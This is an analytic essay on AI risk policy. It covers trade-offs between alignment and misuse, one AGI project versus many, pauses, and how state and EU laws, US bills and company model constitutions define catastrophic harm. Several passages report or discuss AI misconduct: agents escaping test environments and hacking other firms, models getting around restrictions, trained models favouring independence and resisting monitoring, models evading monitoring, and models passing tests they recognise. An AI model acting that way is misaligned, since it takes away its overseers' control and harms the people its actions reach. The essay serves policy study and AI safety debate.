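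Whether Amodei's proposed wait of up to 90 days between models is worthwhile depends heavily on *g*. Suppose the next model would be a superintelligence with a 20% chance of killing everyone, and would otherwise cure ageing and disease at once. About 15 million people would die during a 90-day wait, and launching immediately could be expected to save 12 million of them. If *g* were 10% a year, waiting would reduce the risk by half a percentage point, equivalent to saving about 40 million of the eight billion people alive. If *g* were 1%, the equivalent would be only four million. The wait breaks even when *g* is about 3%. On an impersonal view, even the smaller reduction would justify waiting for hundreds of thousands of years.

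## Where a remedy for one outcome worsens another

Someone has to impose any delay in launching AI, and how they do it affects who controls the technology. Calculations of the best launch date leave this out because they cover only timing. Other remedies have similar side effects, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that focusing on one issue as if nothing else mattered "risks making things worse".

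### Alignment and misuse

People who fear AI takeover want systems that do what people intend. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that achieving this would create a different danger, because a would-be dictator could use a system that reliably follows instructions to take over a country. Nobody could carry out a long plan like this with a system that kept pursuing its own goals.

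They regard this as a trade-off that depends on circumstances. Alignment has a target, the people whose goals the system serves. If the target is a company's board, the system may harm everyone else. If the target includes everyone whose interests matter morally, there is nobody outside it to harm. A statically aligned system shares people's goals at one moment, while a dynamically aligned system keeps following those goals as they change. Dynamic alignment is more useful to a plotter, because the system will adopt whatever the plotter wants next. Static alignment is harder to exploit but can turn into misalignment when people change their minds.

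Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any target would stay fixed in practice, because developers can reuse alignment techniques to give a model new goals. A small amount of further training can overwrite a model's refusals, and users regularly find prompts that get around them. Many safety researchers also want models to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them after training. Anyone who gains control of a corrigible model can redirect it towards a crime.

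Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, which should reduce misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a model with little training in helpfulness would be much less dangerous in the first place. Their point matters little for policy because no company will sell an unhelpful model, so the practical choice is between helpful models that refuse harmful requests reliably and ones that don't.

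Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, tested a version of the trade-off by training models on three "constitutions", or sets of written principles. One was written to make the model accept human authority, another to encourage it to pursue excellence with autonomy and self-respect, and the third to make it generally helpful and harmless. A model criticised and rewrote its answers to fit each constitution, and the researchers used the rewritten answers as training data.

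The subordinate models were the least inclined to resist monitoring or seek power, but they were the most willing to help people do harm, such as making weapons or spreading misinformation. The virtuous models were especially good at refusing such requests, but the more training they received, the more they favoured the kind of independence that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI.

These results are good evidence that obedience alone is a poor safeguard against misuse. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, since all the models were far less capable than that and resisting shutdown in a test is only a stand-in for attempting a takeover. The subordinate constitution was also extreme, because it drew on Aristotle's account of "natural slaves". A company could write a constitution under which a model accepts shutdown but refuses to commit crimes.

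Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest several ways to ease the conflict. Research on robustness would help a model keep its good behaviour when given hostile prompts, without making it easier to steer. Researchers could also develop AI control, which limits the damage a system can do even if it is misaligned. More broadly, they propose "worst-case AI safety", a search for methods that prevent takeover without giving anyone fine control over a model's behaviour. They also want safety tests to cover misuse by developers and by people who steal a model, as well as by customers.

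A very capable system with a fixed goal of resisting misuse might refuse to serve a dictator, but it might also resist developers who tried to fix a flaw in that goal. Technical work can't settle who should have the authority to change a system, which is one reason governance matters.

The possible moral status of AI systems creates another conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that granting digital beings rights might give them less reason to seize power, but could rule out some alignment techniques.

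### One AGI project or many

Companies that race each other have less time for safety, so some people want to merge their work into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that it is very unclear whether this would help. Its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, but regulators might be able to restrain that race without one. Competition also gives companies reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research. A merger's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause near the end. But China might centralise too, perhaps faster, and a government that had created the merged project to beat China would find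 it politically hard to slow down.

A single project would more clearly increase the risk of concentrated power. With no Western rival of similar ability, few outsiders would have the expertise to find a secret loyalty in the project's models. The project would also have little commercial reason to share its best systems, and it would work closely with the government. Officials could reduce this risk by letting many companies adapt and sell the models, or by forbidding the project to lobby politicians. But they could withdraw those rules later, whereas companies in a competitive market have to offer good products to survive.

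A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them, but it would probably attract earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought expects centralisation to help more against weaker thieves than against China, which has great resources and would have an even stronger motive to steal the models.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the US government has taken direct control of AGI development. If the project monopolised the necessary computing power, it could effectively ban anyone else from frontier training. A project without enough caution and security might then damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

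Control could also be shared among governments. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively calls this the most desirable feasible way to govern the transition to superintelligence, though it raises worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a coalition of democracies with fixed voting shares and an interim agreement that expires. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. China might not believe those assurances, and the project would then end a race among democracies but intensify the one with China.

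*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments of speakers on AI risk, records some optimists' claim that rival AI systems would restrain each other, because defensive systems would be at least as smart as any attacker. The argument is more convincing for misuse by a few people than for a failure that nobody can contain. For example, if five projects each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a superintelligence, the chance of at least one failure would be about 23%, compared with 5% for a single project.

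Rendall and colleagues describe a related problem, the "unilateralist's curse". Developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everyone. A 2020 study they cite found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people or organisations that dismissed safety concerns.

### Publishing a model's weights

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, spreads power in a way the developer can't reverse. This is also dangerous, because anyone with the weights can strip out the safety training, and the developer can't recall the copies if it later discovers a dangerous ability. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the overall effect uncertain, because open weights also let independent researchers study alignment with little money, and closed models leave power with a few companies.

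A government that mainly feared engineered pandemics would forbid publishing any model that substantially helped people create them. Someone who mainly feared a coup would want courts, journalists and opposition parties to have models nearly as good as the army's best. The two could agree to publish weaker models immediately and stronger ones after defences had caught up.

Developers could also give vetted outsiders deep access to a model without publishing its weights. This would preserve much of the research benefit but do little to balance power, since the developer could withdraw access. Even open weights are a limited check on a government, because most citizens lack the data centres to run a very large model at scale.

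### The side effects of stopping

Among the side effects of a ban that Bostrom lists, people who fear coups should probably worry most about an exemption for national security. Civilian companies would stop developing advanced AI while the armed forces continued, with less public oversight and perhaps less skill at alignment. The armed forces, which are well placed to seize power, would then have the strongest systems. An international agreement without that exemption would avoid this problem, but it would need to be enforced, and Bostrom fears that the enforcement regime might eventually lead to global totalitarianism.

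Enforcement would also become more intrusive over time. At first, inspectors could watch only data centres. But if people could eventually build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, as Rendall and colleagues expect, governments would have to monitor ordinary computers and their users, or accept that the ban had failed.

However, surveillance might be needed even without a ban. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warn that superintelligence might invent cheap doomsday weapons, and that containing them could require surveillance too. A fair comparison therefore weighs the monitoring needed to enforce a ban against the monitoring needed to live safely with what superintelligence might invent.

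Campaigning for a pause can backfire even if no pause follows. If governments ignore the warnings and no catastrophe happens, people may stop listening to those who gave them. AI companies may unite against their critics and reduce the influence of safety researchers. Badly designed rules could add paperwork without reducing the main danger. Bostrom also mentions recession and political violence, but accepts that calls for a pause could bring more money for safety research as a compromise. He calls these harms plausible but doesn't estimate how likely each one is, so his list is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one.

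### Racing a rival state

Supporters of racing want to prevent domination by a foreign power, but a race leaves researchers less time to learn from each generation of models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the reply that slowing AI progress would also slow safety research, because that research depends on having advanced models. This is a reason to build such models, but not to hurry on to the next generation.

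A race could also cause a war. Rendall and colleagues note that governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two rivals might both expect to win. AI weapons would leave less time for decisions in a crisis. A state that was falling behind might even let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Someone who fears foreign tyranny above all could accept these points and still choose to race if they were sure the rival would.

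### A comparison with invented numbers

This example uses invented probabilities to show how framing can change a decision. A government is choosing between a strict halt, which it intends to lift one day, and continued development under regulation.

| Final outcome | Strict halt | Regulated development |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 5% | 15% |
| Human tyranny | 5% | 8% |
| Superintelligence never built | 20% | 2% |
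| Superintelligence built with good results | 70% | 75% |

Count takeover and tyranny as total losses, each with a value of 1, and good results as no loss. Never building superintelligence counts as a fraction *w* of a total loss. The expected losses are then:

- Strict halt: 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.20*w* = 0.10 + 0.20*w*
- Regulated development: 0.15 + 0.08 + 0.02*w* = 0.23 + 0.02*w*

The halt is better when 0.18*w* is less than 0.13, which means when *w* is below about 0.72.

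Suppose two people accept every probability in the table. One thinks a free and prosperous society without superintelligence would miss only 30% of what matters (*w* = 0.3), which gives an expected loss of 0.16 under the halt and about 0.24 under regulated development. The other thinks it would miss 90% (*w* = 0.9), which gives 0.28 under the halt and about 0.25 under regulated development. The first will recommend the halt and the second regulated development. Each may call the other's policy too dangerous, as if they disagreed about the facts, even though their forecasts are identical.

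Different probabilities can have the same effect as different value judgments. The threshold for *w* would fall from 0.72 to 0.44 if better regulation cut the risk of takeover from 15% to 10%, or if enforcing the halt raised the risk of tyranny from 5% to 10%. Evidence could bear on either claim. The threshold would also fall to 0.44 if someone kept the original probabilities but counted takeover as only half a total loss, perhaps because they expected the AI systems to let people live well. Opponents therefore need to state their forecasts and their values separately to find out what they disagree about.

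The disagreement about *w* would not matter if the halt had less than a 15% chance of becoming permanent and the difference went to good results. The halt would then be better even for someone who counted never building superintelligence as a total loss. Good evidence that governments could end a halt on time might therefore change more minds than an argument about the value of the far future.

People can also give reasons for their choice of *w*. The risk limits from Bostrom's choice between now and never can serve as values of *w*, because they equal the share of expected life that people lose without superintelligence. When *w* is 0.97, regulated development is the better option. With the 3% discount on future years, *w* falls to 0.44 and the halt is better. The example leaves out people who die during a temporary halt, and including them would count against the halt on a person-affecting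 view.

### Measures that help under most framings

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look for "uniform improvements", measures that reduce the risk of either takeover or misuse without increasing the other risk. Their examples include risk assessments by outsiders with extensive access to a model, clear liability for harm, and identity checks on customers who buy computing power. They also want developers to submit safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They think social measures like these rarely increase one risk while reducing the other.

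People with very different values may also agree on the direction in which policy should change. Bostrom and colleagues ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change someone's policy preferences, whatever those are to begin with. A socialist and a libertarian may disagree about how much governments should regulate, but both have reason to want more safety work than they would for an ordinary technology. This method doesn't remove every conflict. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest considering paths that give someone enough power to stabilise the world in an emergency, which is close to what people who fear coups want to prevent.

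The table applies this test to five measures.

| Measure | What it helps with | Where support runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by outsiders | Finding dangerous goals, dangerous abilities and ordinary faults | When evaluators gain the power to block a release |
| Security against theft | Keeping dangerous models from terrorists and rival states | When secrecy also keeps out independent researchers and courts |
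| Incident reporting | Learning from accidents and near misses | When a report would expose military secrets or teach attackers |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposing secret loyalties, hidden accidents and illegal orders | In classified projects |
| A tested ability to pause | Gaining time in an emergency | When people must decide who can order a pause and what ends it |

Most of these measures provide information or keep options open, so people can support them without agreeing on what to do next. If the measures cut the risk of takeover by two percentage points under both policies in the example, both policies would improve and the threshold would stay at 0.72, so supporters and opponents of a halt would each have a reason to adopt them.

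These measures still have limits. A model that recognises a test can pass an outside evaluation, and whistleblower protection achieves little once AI has replaced the staff who might have spoken up. Gradual disempowerment could continue without a theft, an accident or an illegal order. A pause button gives power to whoever controls it, particularly if they can stop their opponents' systems while keeping their own running. Regular drills would test whether a company could stop its systems safely, but not whether its managers would do so when a competitor was catching up.

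### Choosing while the disagreement continues

A legislature could choose the policy that minimises expected loss, as in the example. If half its members set *w* at 0.3 and the other half at 0.9, it could use the average, 0.6, and choose the halt. But those who count trillions of future lives would object that far more is at stake on their view than on any other. Setting every total loss at 1 rejects that claim without an argument, while accepting it could let one ethical view determine the choice regardless of the others.

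A government could instead try to avoid the worst case. If it compares only each policy's worst possible outcome, it can't choose between them, because takeover is possible under both. It could choose the policy that makes the worst outcome less likely, which favours the halt if takeover is worst. People who consider permanent stagnation just as bad as extinction would add the probabilities of the bad outcomes and get 30% for the halt and 25% for regulated development. Rendall and colleagues make a milder case for caution, arguing that it would be foolish to ignore a possible existential danger even if the fear is probably unfounded. That supports spending money on safety, but it doesn't settle how much benefit to give up.

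Preferring reversible steps requires less agreement about probabilities and values. A government can lift a halt or publish weights later, but it can't recall published weights, and it may be unable to shut down a superintelligence. Forethought favours an interim agreement, which fits this preference because it leaves permanent arrangements until later. Bostrom's policy of launching when test results are good enough, instead of on a fixed date, also allows for new evidence.

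However, a delay cannot be reversed for people who die during it. A halt may also become harder to lift as inspectors, security services and protected industries come to depend on it. Legislators could reduce that danger by having one body decide whether to extend a halt and another enforce it, and by requiring both to practise restarting development as well as stopping it.

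## What laws, proposals and company rules treat as the main danger

No government has yet imposed a halt on frontier AI. The laws passed so far mostly require AI companies to publish safety plans and report accidents. Each law defines the harm it is meant to prevent, and that definition determines which outcomes companies and officials have to look for.

### More than 50 people in a single incident

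California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, centers on "catastrophic risk" (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI laws). The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

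The law's threshold of fifty people is tiny by the standards of research on existential risk. Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe, a tenth of the world's population, is about 16 million times higher. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires a thousand times as much damage as the law does. But a low threshold suits a law that mainly collects information and gives the state no power to stop a release. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

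New York's legislators first passed a stricter bill, in 2025. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", as the law firm Hunton explains in *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of damage. The amended text that replaced the bill in 2026, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's definition, so fewer people need to be at risk before the law applies, but it no longer prohibits dangerous models. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align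 More Closely with California Law*.

Both laws are well suited to the dangers of misaligned AI and of a cult with an engineered virus, but poorly suited to the danger of a coup. A robot army that follows a president's orders is under human oversight and is not evading its user's control. A massacre by that army would apparently fall outside the definition, however many people it killed, unless the AI also helped with a weapon of mass destruction.

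The laws also exclude risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A coup would be unlawful, but buying the robots beforehand might be lawful, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want safeguards to apply at that stage. The exclusion may be weak evidence of anyone's priorities, because American states generally cannot regulate federal operations.

The words "single incident" exclude gradual disempowerment, which might happen without any incident, and most of the smaller harms that Kasirzadeh thinks could add up to a collapse.

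Some near misses may also escape the reporting rules. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. On a plain reading, a company might not have to report an agent that escaped its systems and hacked another firm, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, if nobody was hurt and the agent had not deceived the company in this way. That makes the laws less useful as the source of early warnings that lawmakers wanted.

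### The European code's four risks

The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of risks. It regulates AI in areas such as hiring and credit scoring, which partly satisfies critics who want governments to deal with present harms. It also places extra binding duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet those duties.

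The final code specifies four systemic risks, which the law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions. The code sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to qualify. It covers AI that helps a human hacker find and exploit software flaws, whereas California's definition includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, even if no one has been hurt.

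Power concentration appears in the code, but less prominently. Signatories must look for systemic risks beyond the four specified ones, and must draw on a list of examples that includes concentration of power, threats to democratic processes and "non-human welfare". A developer could consider one of these and conclude that its model poses no such risk. The code also lists "lawlessness" among the tendencies that can make a model dangerous. This is relevant to coups because a military system trained to respect the law might refuse an illegal order. Gilbert + Tobin note that early drafts also included infringement of fundamental rights among the specified risks, but the drafters later removed it from that list.

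Gradual disempowerment fits none of the four well. An economy could stop depending on human workers even if people could still shut down every model in it and no model had manipulated anyone. The AI Act also does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so the European rules, like the American ones, do not cover the armed forces.

### Three bills in Congress

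By early December 2026, American legislators had three serious frontier AI bills before them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

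| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| How the government can stop one | By blocking a model it finds dangerous | By refusing the approval that every release of an advanced model needs | By blocking a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, or by an emergency order |
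| Limit on how fast capabilities grow | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires one |

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive proposal and would set no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR would create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The administration restricted two Anthropic models in June without needing a new law.

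SAFE differs most in when its rules apply. Its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally and again before release. A rule that applies only at release would come too late if a system got out during development, as several did in 2026, or if a company's own executives used an unreleased model to gain power. The act would also make developers liable for *unintended* actions their models take against other people. This liability targets misalignment, since a model that helps a criminal or a dictator as instructed is doing what its user intended.

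The act's most unusual provision would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation make companies set limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" and stay within them. The center could also require companies to keep a specified level of meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. No other bill addresses the intelligence explosion so directly. But MIRI could object that limiting the rate of growth would only delay superintelligence, because it doesn't cap capabilities.

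Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to come into force, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If AI progress continued at the pace METR has measured, the length of tasks that models can handle would grow more than tenfold in those 18 months.

The bill's sponsors describe the danger in terms of recent events. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. Maloy, the only Republican behind any of the three bills, wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before wide release. Campaigners have used stronger language. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports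 and Common Cause, wrote to Senate leaders that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". They asked for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and the right of states to set stricter rules. Someone who feared only serious accidents could also support these measures.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group said it did too little about advanced AI. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. In the Senate, John Kennedy planned a bill for an AI kill switch, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in mid-September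 that none of these had a date for a vote. Sanders's proposed ban is the closest of the three to MIRI's programme and to the Statement on Superintelligence. A kill switch is compatible with continued development, provided the system does not bypass it.

### What the companies' leaders and staff ask for

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). The request concerns AI systems doing AI research, a process that people with different fears could all want to slow. Lifland and colleagues want pacing mainly to reduce existential risk. They add that slower American progress would slow China, because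 Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. If they are right, a government that fears a Chinese lead has less reason to reject such limits.

Amodei's essays combine several framings. His September plan had three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have; democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together; and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation built on five principles. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit the models to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work among their staff. Speed limits would stop AI from fully automating its own improvement, and development at the frontier would slow more generally. The proposal also includes the wait of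 60 to 90 days between models.

He rejects a pause as both infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. His fear of losing control of AI leads him to want some caution, but his concerns about rivals and about delaying AI's benefits limit how much. A delay of two or three months may be about as much as someone with all three concerns will accept, but he does not show that this is long enough to make a dangerous system safe.

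An earlier essay of his, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, paid more attention to abuses by government. Its proposals, as Ojha lists them in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, include limits on domestic autonomous weapons, safeguards on government use of AI, and a right for citizens to use AI when they deal with the government. These proposals address power concentration more directly than either state law does. The five principles in the November essay, by contrast, concern how companies build and test models, so restricting a president's use of a well-tested model would require separate legislation.

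David Sacks alleges "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry leader is shaping the rules to suit itself. The charge deserves an answer because licences and audits take a smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a newcomer's. California and New York partly address this by placing their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A mandatory wait between models could also hurt the leading company, although it might protect that company if competitors had to wait too.

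A confidential bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress further supports the charge. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would let the government block only models that threatened harm above California's thresholds. Politico, which published the draft in October, reported that officials would have to persuade a court that the danger was imminent. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies". The draft came a month before Amodei's second essay, which proposes government power to block risky training, so the company's position may have changed.

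### Rules written for the models

Companies also write rules for their models' behaviour, which can cover more outcomes than the statutes do. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic counts a global takeover, by AI systems or by a group of people, among the worst possible outcomes. It says the group could include its own employees or Anthropic itself. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, much as soldiers and officials have refused in past coups. It also wants Claude to protect people's ability to think for themselves, and it treats Claude's moral status as an open question.

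The constitution covers more than any statute discussed here, but it is also much easier to change, because Anthropic wrote it and can rewrite it. It works through training, which does not always succeed, as the Claude models that got around restrictions in 2026 showed. It would protect people least from executives who could secretly retrain the model.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. That order suits a company whose main worry is a model that departs from what people want. It does less to guard against users who want something terrible, so that protection depends on the boundaries and on harm minimisation. Human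 agency is the value closest to Kulveit and colleagues' concern, but a model can respect each user's choices while its users together hand over the economy to AI.

Hashim and colleagues report that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". The phrase addresses the fear of AI takeover but doesn't specify which people would be in control, which matters to anyone who fears a coup.

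### Falling behind, and losing control

The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan treated falling behind as the main danger. In the introduction, reproduced online by Ernest Chiang, Sacks and two other officials write that "the AI race is America's to win". The plan treats other dangers as secondary. The summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) lists model evaluations, biosecurity and safeguards against deepfakes alongside removing regulations and building infrastructure. A later White House proposal, described in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), would override state AI laws and create no new regulators.

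By the autumn the administration was also talking about safety. On September 29 Donald Trump and six AI companies signed an Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summarized its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. The administration has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, and Amodei credits it with setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

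The administration still wants to win the AI race, but it now accepts safety measures that don't have to slow the United States down. Audits and a hotline meet that condition, but a limit on the growth of AI capabilities would meet it only if China accepted one too.

China's economic planning agency said on November 3 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the life cycle of AI systems. The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet that authoritative. The essay is not a law, and a government that fears a technology may still race to build it. But part of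 the case for racing assumes that China would never discuss limits, and the essay is some evidence against that assumption.

International declarations are vaguer. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web reported that the text contains no deadlines or common risk limits. Neither the United States nor China signed. On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. His appeal could cover almost any of the feared outcomes, which makes it easier to support but leaves negotiators to choose between them later.

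### The comparison

The table sets the main documents side by side. The entries for the three bills follow Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

| Document | Danger at its centre | What gives it force | Power concentration | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | One incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Fines for failing to publish, report or follow a safety plan | Not covered | Not covered |
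| EU code of practice | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Binding duties under the AI Act | An example of a further risk to consider | Only where manipulation is involved |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR (proposed) | Dangerous frontier models | Power to block a model or refuse approval | No specific measure | No specific measure |
| SAFE AI (proposed) | Dangerous models and runaway AI research | Power to block models, halt them and limit their growth | No specific measure | Human oversight, but only of AI development |
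| Accord on Super Intelligence | Poorly controlled frontier AI | Voluntary promises | Board oversight of companies | Not addressed |
| Claude's constitution | Takeover by AI or by people | Training; Anthropic can change it | Named as one of the worst outcomes | Partly, through people's ability to think for themselves |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | AI that departs from human intent | Training; OpenAI can change it | Depends on OpenAI's boundaries | Partly, through human agency |

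The binding rules mostly cover harms that arrive suddenly and have an identifiable cause. A human seizure of power appears as a central danger only in documents that companies wrote for their own models and can revise whenever they like.

### Why the binding rules are narrower

One reason is that courts need harms they can measure. A prosecutor can prove that an incident injured 51 people, but there is no agreed measure of how much influence humanity has lost, or of how far a future falls short of the best one. A company training a model doesn't need such a measure, because a written description and some examples may be enough. This helps explain why Anthropic could include subjects that California's legislators left out.

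Enforcing a law also requires someone to hold responsible. If a model helps to make a virus, officials can investigate its developer. In gradual disempowerment, thousands of companies each make a legal and sensible decision to automate, and fining any one of them would achieve little. A coup has culprits, but they may control the police and the ministry that enforces the law. All three bills would place the new regulator in the Commerce Department, under the president, so it would be poorly placed to restrain a president.

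Existing law may explain some of the gaps. Constitutions, criminal codes and competition law already deal with seizures of power and monopolies, so legislators who leave these out of an AI statute do not necessarily think they are unlikely. But those laws have always relied on people who could refuse an illegal order. A legislature that assumed the laws would work as before would overlook the change that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear most, which is that AI could replace those people.

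The agents that escaped in 2026 probably mattered too, because they gave legislators concrete cases to cite, whereas no one has yet used obedient machines to stage a coup. Basing rules on observed failures is reasonable, but it favours dangers that first appear as failures people can survive.

None of the statutes counts a late cure as a harm, and California's mentions medical advances only in its opening findings. Legislators have instead dealt with delay through procedure, particularly the burden of proof. Under MONITOR, a model would stay off the market until the government approved it, so if nobody could tell whether it was safe, patients would have to wait for any benefit it might bring. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the same model would go on sale unless officials proved that a catastrophe was imminent, and the public would bear the risk. Choosing between the two rules requires the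 same judgements as Bostrom's calculations, though neither sets a tolerable level of risk.

Some of the missing outcomes could fit into ordinary law. New York already makes large private developers name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. A legislature could similarly require disclosure of who can change the instructions of an AI system that the police or the army uses, and how many other people have to agree. A false disclosure would be as easy to prosecute as a false safety report. Gradual disempowerment is harder to legislate against, but a law could require public agencies to show each year that they can still do essential work without AI, and an auditor could check.
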